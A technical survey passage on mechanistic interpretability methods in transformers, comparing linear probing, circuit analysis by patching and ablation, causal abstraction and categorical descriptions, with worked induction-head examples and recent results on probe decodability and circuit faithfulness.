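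The paper reports competitive accuracy, but only for small models. It also says that interactions across many layers will probably be hard to interpret, even with an exact decomposition, and describes extending the approach to modern architectures as ongoing work. In transformers, replacing the feedforward blocks with bilinear ones still leaves the softmax and the division in normalisation, so the weights give an exact account of each bilinear block but not of the whole network.

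### Structure that a transformer learned

Duneau distinguishes models that are compositional by construction from models that only behave compositionally. A standard transformer can behave compositionally without built-in grammar. In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) studied a transformer with two encoder layers, two decoder layers and eight heads per layer. Each exercise required the model to infer an invented operation from examples and apply it to new symbols.

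Suppose that in the examples A means red, B means blue, D means pink, and "B S D" gives "pink blue pink". The question is "A S B". The model solves such problems in three steps.

1. Unbind: heads trace each colour in the example's answer back to the symbol it came from. Pink comes from D in third place and blue from B in first place, so S produces the pattern third, first, third.
2. Rebind: other heads link the colours to the symbols in the question. Red now belongs to first place and blue to third place.
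3. Produce: the decoder follows the pattern and outputs "blue red blue".

The model was trained on 10,000 exercises and answered 94% of 2,000 new ones correctly. The test combined symbols and operations in ways that had not occurred in training, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Tang and colleagues found the circuit by disabling heads and measuring what the remaining ones could do. They also report that they could steer the answers predictably by editing activations.

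The model has no box that stands for S. It stores positions and colours separately and uses positions as pointers, so it can handle an operation it has never seen. A DisCoCirc model would need a trained box for every new verb, unless its designers defined the verb in terms of existing ones. However, the transformer's training data partly filled the role that grammar has in DisCoCirc. The meanings of symbols and operations kept changing between exercises, which gave a large advantage to a model that could rebind them.

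Tang and colleagues describe a minimal circuit and leave out feedforward blocks. Other heads can partly perform the same functions, so the circuit isn't a complete account of the network. They found it again in a model with different settings, but both models are small and the task is artificial.

Unlike the stories about people walking, this experiment tests new combinations rather than greater length. Tang and colleagues generated training and test exercises by the same rules, with two to five colours in an operation's output. DisCoCirc succeeded with more than twice as many people as in training, using a few hundred stories and some built-in rules. The transformer needed many more examples, but it needed no grammar, and its designers didn't have to know in advance which parts the solution would need. The four-direction model, by contrast, failed because its designers had allowed one qubit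 where the task required two.

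## The same behaviour under probing, circuit analysis and categorical description

Continuing A B … A with B is a simpler task than applying an invented operation, and every method discussed so far can be used to study it. In the two-layer example with the sequence A B C A, one head writes "preceded by A" into the vector at position 2. A later head, at position 4, finds that entry and copies B.

### Reading the previous token

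For each possible label, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of a vector's entries, and it predicts the label with the largest sum. To probe for the previous token, researchers collect vectors from many positions, label each with the token at the preceding position, fit the weights on part of the data and measure accuracy on the rest. In the two-head model, the probe should succeed after the first layer, where the second set of entries contains the previous token's identity.

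A probe can also score highly without any head moving information from the previous token. "Obama" usually follows "Barack", so a probe can often guess the previous token from the current one. Researchers can check for this by training another probe on the embeddings, or by using random text, where the current token doesn't help predict the previous one.

A probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains, a probe can score well just by memorising word identities, and researchers introduced control tasks to detect this. A control task gives each word a random label, such as 7 for every occurrence of "ring", and the same kind of probe is trained to predict these labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.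 Suppose a large probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy and learns the random labels with 92%, while a linear probe gets 95% and 70%. The linear probe's selectivity is 25 points and the large probe's is 5, so the linear probe's result is better evidence about the activations, even though it makes more mistakes.

When probing for the previous token, the test on random text is more useful than a control task, because the correct label varies between occurrences of the same word. But neither test shows that the model uses the information. If the second head's query-key matrix gave no weight to the second set of entries, induction would fail, but the probe would be just as accurate.

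### Removing what the probe finds

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues tested whether a model uses what a probe finds, with a method called amnesic probing. They took the direction that a probe had found, deleted it from the activations, let the model continue, and measured how much its performance changed. In the two-head model, deleting the second set of entries at position 2 has the same effect as removing the first head. Induction fails, which shows that this model does use what the probe finds.

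Recent experiments show that the two often come apart:

- *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small models that process nested brackets. Probes could read the nesting depth, a distance and the bracket at the top of the stack. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect, while blocking attention to the top bracket ruined performance. The two interventions differ in kind, so their effects are not strictly comparable.
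- In vision transformers that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a gap in both directions. Vectors in the middle layers affected the answer although probes could barely read the count from them. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from vectors that had no effect on the answer.
- In Chameleon-7B, a model of images and text, a probe along a single direction was 100% accurate at layer 5, where intervening on that direction also had its largest effect. But the probe was informative throughout layers 0 to 15, so it could not have located layer 5 by itself, as *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) points out.

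In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on Gemma-2-9B. The model was instructed to judge factual statements wrongly, answering "True" or "False". The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features in two ways. The first ranking used the size of w·dᵢ, where w is the probe's weight vector and dᵢ is the direction of feature i. This measures how strongly the probe responds to the feature. The second used how much a small change in the feature affected the model's preference for "True". Only about 12% of the top features were the same in both rankings.

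They then removed groups of features and counted how many answers changed.

| Features removed | Main test | Average of five resamples | Held-out statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 13% to 27% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| On the probe's list only | 6% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the removals had not simply broken it. However, the 27% comes from the main test, which used the same statements to choose the features and measure their effect. On held-out statements, the lead over the probe's other features is much smaller. The features on both lists also had an advantage because Tiwari and colleagues had selected them partly for their influence on the answer.

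The first ranking also has a simpler weakness, which is that it ignores how active a feature is. A feature with w·dᵢ = 0.9 contributes nothing to the probe's sum when it is inactive, while one with w·dᵢ = 0.3 and an activation of 10 contributes 3. Removing the top 16 features changed 6.1% of answers under the first ranking, but 17.6% when the ranking included activation. The probe therefore contained useful causal information, but its weights alone were a poor guide to it. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) also describes cases where probe directions were used successfully to steer models, which would be hard to explain if such directions never mattered.

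### What to put in place of a head

Circuit analysts intervene on the heads directly, replacing a head's output with zero, its average output, or its output on another prompt (called patching). The choice of replacement can determine which heads they find.

Suppose an analyst patches the first head of the induction mechanism, using A D C A as the other prompt. In both prompts, position 2 comes after A, so the head writes the same thing, and patching it changes nothing and makes it look irrelevant. If the other prompt is E B C A, the patched head writes "preceded by E", the later head finds no match, and induction fails.

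*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports this problem in a programming task where both prompts in each pair used the same variable name, so patching would have left out the part of the circuit that copies the name. The researchers used average outputs instead, which gave more complete circuits. They acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by the stricter standard of causal scrubbing, which replaces activations based on what should be irrelevant under the proposed explanation.

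Setting a head's output to zero can mislead in the opposite way. If a head outputs 10 on every prompt and a later component subtracts 10, setting the head to zero shifts the result by 10, while patching has no effect. The head carries no information about the prompt, but the network relies on its constant output. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with those from other inputs gave completely contradictory results for the same neurons.

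The size of a circuit also depends on whether removed connections are patched or set to zero. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied ACDC, a program that removes connections with little effect on a network's output, to GPT-2. They tested indirect object identification, in which the model has to supply the right name. With patching, the circuits had 353 connections on average and got 90.75% of the answers right. With zeros and the same threshold, they had 2,195 connections and got 87.5% right.

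### Seventy-five circuits for copying

A faithfulness score compares the full model's performance with its performance when the analyst disables everything outside the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such scores depend on the details. It uses a behaviour close to induction, in which the model is given A B C D … A B C and has to predict D.

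Researchers ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tested each model on tokens from four frequency bands and on one mixed sample, with three runs per condition, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. Someone comparing the circuit diagrams might conclude that the models copy rare and common tokens by different mechanisms.

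Further tests did not support this. Connections found in only one band also helped with tokens from the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated runs on the same band produced different circuits. To check that their tests could detect a difference in mechanism, the researchers trained small transformers to copy under one cue and to recall a memorised answer under another. The tests separated the two mechanisms, but they could have missed very small differences, or differences between features inside a single component.

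The analysis also depended on which connections the researchers kept. The induction circuit needs the first head's connection to the second head's keys. Many studies keep all outgoing connections of every head in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Keeping them all raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected ones.

Chen and colleagues argue that GPT-2 has many separate mechanisms for one task. They searched for circuits while penalising reuse of connections, and set everything outside each circuit to zero. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both chose the right name every time but shared only 96 connections. Over 20 runs, the circuits had only 11 connections in common.

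Their results also fit a more cautious reading. Removing the first circuit from GPT-2 leaves more than nine tenths of the second in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about the level of guessing. The second circuit's success in isolation therefore doesn't show that it can do the task by itself inside the normal network. Three of the 11 shared connections form a path through the first feedforward block and one head in layer 10. This path alone gets 86.7% of answers right, and cutting any two of its connections in the full model reduces accuracy to about 31%. But when Chen and colleagues treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks, they found good circuits that included none of these three connections.

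*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found no such alternatives for a different behaviour. After removing a circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85, the researchers repeated the search in four models with up to 4 billion parameters. The best remaining circuit scored below 0.0005. But their method ranks connections by estimated importance, so it may miss combinations that a search designed to find alternatives would find.

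If the exact connections vary even within one model, a claim about induction in other models has to be about something more general. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) looked for heads that attend to the previous token in nine training runs at each of four Pythia sizes. Such heads consistently emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, but their position in the network varied more than their timing. Trott measured only attention patterns, so a head he counted might attend to the previous token without writing that token's identity where an induction head could use it.

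### The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability

Researchers often use substitutes such as transcoders to trace circuits through feedforward blocks. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) ask how far a substitute's output can differ from the original block's when the input changes slightly. They call a substitute δ-equivalent to a block on a set of inputs if, for every input in the set, each entry of its output is within δ of the corresponding entry of the block's output. A sparse autoencoder's output is compared with its own input, which it should reproduce.

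Suppose a block replaces negative numbers with zero, and its substitute computes 0.5x + 0.5. The two agree at x = −1 and x = 1, so the substitute looks perfect if the test data contain only these values. But at x = 0 the block returns 0 and the substitute returns 0.5. This is the largest difference between them on the interval from −1 to 1, so the smallest valid δ there is 0.5.

Real blocks have far too many inputs to check individually, so Ladner and Althoff find bounds.

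1. They choose a word in a sentence and paraphrase the text before it, for example by replacing one word with a synonym.
2. They record the word's activation vector for every paraphrase and take the smallest box that contains all these vectors.
3. They search the box for points where the substitute and the original differ greatly. The largest difference they find is a lower bound on δ.
4. A verifier encloses each nonlinear function between two parallel lines and calculates the largest difference this allows. The result is an upper bound.

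In the example, the block's function lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5. Subtracting the substitute leaves a value between −0.5 and 0, so the upper bound on the absolute difference is 0.5, which is exact. In general, the enclosure is looser. Ladner and Althoff prove that their procedure is sound: if it certifies a value of δ, the absolute difference does not exceed δ anywhere in the box. A value that it fails to certify may still be correct.

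For GPT-2, both bounds rise in later layers, so looseness in the verifier can't explain the whole increase. Retraining a sparse autoencoder in layer 6 with a penalty on the size of the possible error cut the upper bound by about 90% and the average number of active features from 74 to 14. The remaining bound was still large, with a median of about 50, while the boxes typically extended only about 0.7 from their centres. For boxes with a radius of only 0.01, retraining raised the median bound from 11 to 30. The new autoencoder was more robust but less accurate near the original sentence.

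The features themselves reportedly change when a sentence is reworded. After one word was replaced with a synonym, the overlap between the 20 strongest features before and after fell as low as 0.27 in GPT-2's worst layer. This overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists, so 0.27 means 8 or 9 of the 20 were shared. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, about two were shared. In Gemma 2 2B, biology-related features for a request to "culture a sample" disappear when "someone" is changed to "somebody".

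But these figures come from the worst point that a search could find inside the box, not from the paraphrased sentences themselves. If two paraphrases give the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the box also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), which neither sentence produces. With 768 entries, as in GPT-2, a box has 2⁷⁶⁸ corners. In the Gemma example, the search specifically suppressed the biological features, and nothing shows that using the synonym "somebody" would have done so. The experiment therefore shows that an auditor can't rule out such a change, but not that one synonym causes it.

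A change in features also doesn't necessarily mean that the substitute is unfaithful. GPT-2's next-token prediction changed for 21% of the one-word paraphrases, and Ladner and Althoff accept that a faithful substitute should follow such changes. The paper appeared in September 2026 and seems to have no published reply yet. Despite its broad title, it tests sparse autoencoders and transcoders but not probes or circuits of heads.

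Ladner and Althoff want to cover a whole model by verifying each block separately and checking that its output box fits inside the next block's input box. This resembles the rule that two arrows compose only if one ends where the other begins, but here the check depends on trained weights. The check doesn't yet succeed because the boxes they used are too small, by a factor of about five in layer 6 of GPT-2.

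### A program and a diagram

Causal abstraction requires a candidate program to test. One program for induction first finds the position after the earlier copy of the current token, then returns the token at that position. For the sequence A B C A, the position is 2 and the program returns B.

For the interchange intervention, suppose the source is D A E A, where the position is 3 and the answer is E. Inserting position 3 into the program's run on A B C A makes the program return C, the third token. In the network, the position corresponds to the second head's attention pattern, and swapping in that pattern from the source also gives C. Swapping in the head's output instead gives E. The two swaps distinguish where the network attends from what it copies, which a list of important heads does not do. But the researcher has to think of the program first, and the result means little if the alignment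 map can be arbitrarily complicated.

A string diagram shows that a one-layer model can't learn this mechanism, whatever its weights, because no wire from position 1 reaches the key at position 2. In a two-layer model with 12 heads per layer, the diagram allows any of 144 pairs of heads to carry out the mechanism, since all of them have the right types. Identifying the pair that does so requires examining the trained weights or intervening on the model.

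The table compares the four methods. The model sizes are the largest in the studies described so far, and other researchers may have applied these methods to larger models.

| | Linear probing | Circuit analysis | Causal abstraction | Categorical description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input needed | Activations with labels | A task, prompts and replacement values | A proposed program and pairs of inputs | The model's wiring |
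| Uses trained weights? | Yes, through the activations | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Kind of claim | This vector contains the previous token | These heads do the copying | The network follows this program | These parts fit together, and those have no path between them |
| How the claim could fail | The probe does no better than on a control task | Disabling the heads has no effect | A swap gives the wrong output | The types or the proof contain an error |
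| Largest model tested | Gemma-2-9B | Claude 3.5 Haiku through a substitute, 4 billion parameters directly | Pythia, 410 million parameters | Small purpose-built models |
| Known failure | Finds information that the model doesn't use | Different circuits fit the same behaviour | Unrestricted maps fit any algorithm | Trained and random networks look the same |

### Does formalisation lead to discoveries?

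Gauderis and colleagues divide explaining a network into three stages: decomposing it, describing the parts and validating the descriptions. They argue that if the decomposition is poor, each description can be correct while the descriptions together explain little. They conclude that researchers need a formal framework to verify, compare and combine explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, similarly want to define the field precisely, and they require its explanations to be causal and falsifiable.

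The copying experiments support part of this case. Two teams could have published different circuits for the same behaviour and disagreed about the mechanism, even though both circuits carried out the same computation. They could also have reported very different accuracies for the same circuit because they kept different connections. Such disputes are hard to settle without agreed definitions of a circuit, an intervention and sameness. Causal abstraction has already helped, and Bayat Makou and colleagues credit it with putting several kinds of patching in a common framework.

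Sceptics can answer that the practical remedies came from experiments that don't need a functor. Researchers found the problem with outgoing connections by running the same circuit in two ways, and detected the false differences between frequency bands by testing each circuit on the other bands. Gauderis and colleagues concentrate on decomposition and say that the other two stages need separate treatment. None of the categorical papers discussed so far reports a previously unknown circuit in a standard trained transformer.

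The objection is weaker if "formalism" includes more than category theory. Elhage and colleagues used their matrix algebra to work out how induction heads work. Pearce and colleagues found a negation circuit by decomposing bilinear layers, though they had to use a modified architecture. Ladner and Althoff mention work on vision models in which researchers discover circuits automatically and prove guarantees about them. These cases show that mathematics can help people find mechanisms, but each analysis uses trained weights, which most categorical accounts leave out.

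Sun and Toneva's method for comparing networks without naming their algorithms comes closest to a counterexample within causal abstraction, which does have a categorical form. On name completion it mostly confirmed what circuit analysts had already found, but it also gave unexpectedly high similarity scores to two pairs of models from different families, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva don't know why, but suggest that the heads that copy names may have similar representations. Circuit analysts could test this by comparing those heads in the four models. If they found a shared mechanism that earlier studies had missed, the formal method would have led to a discovery.
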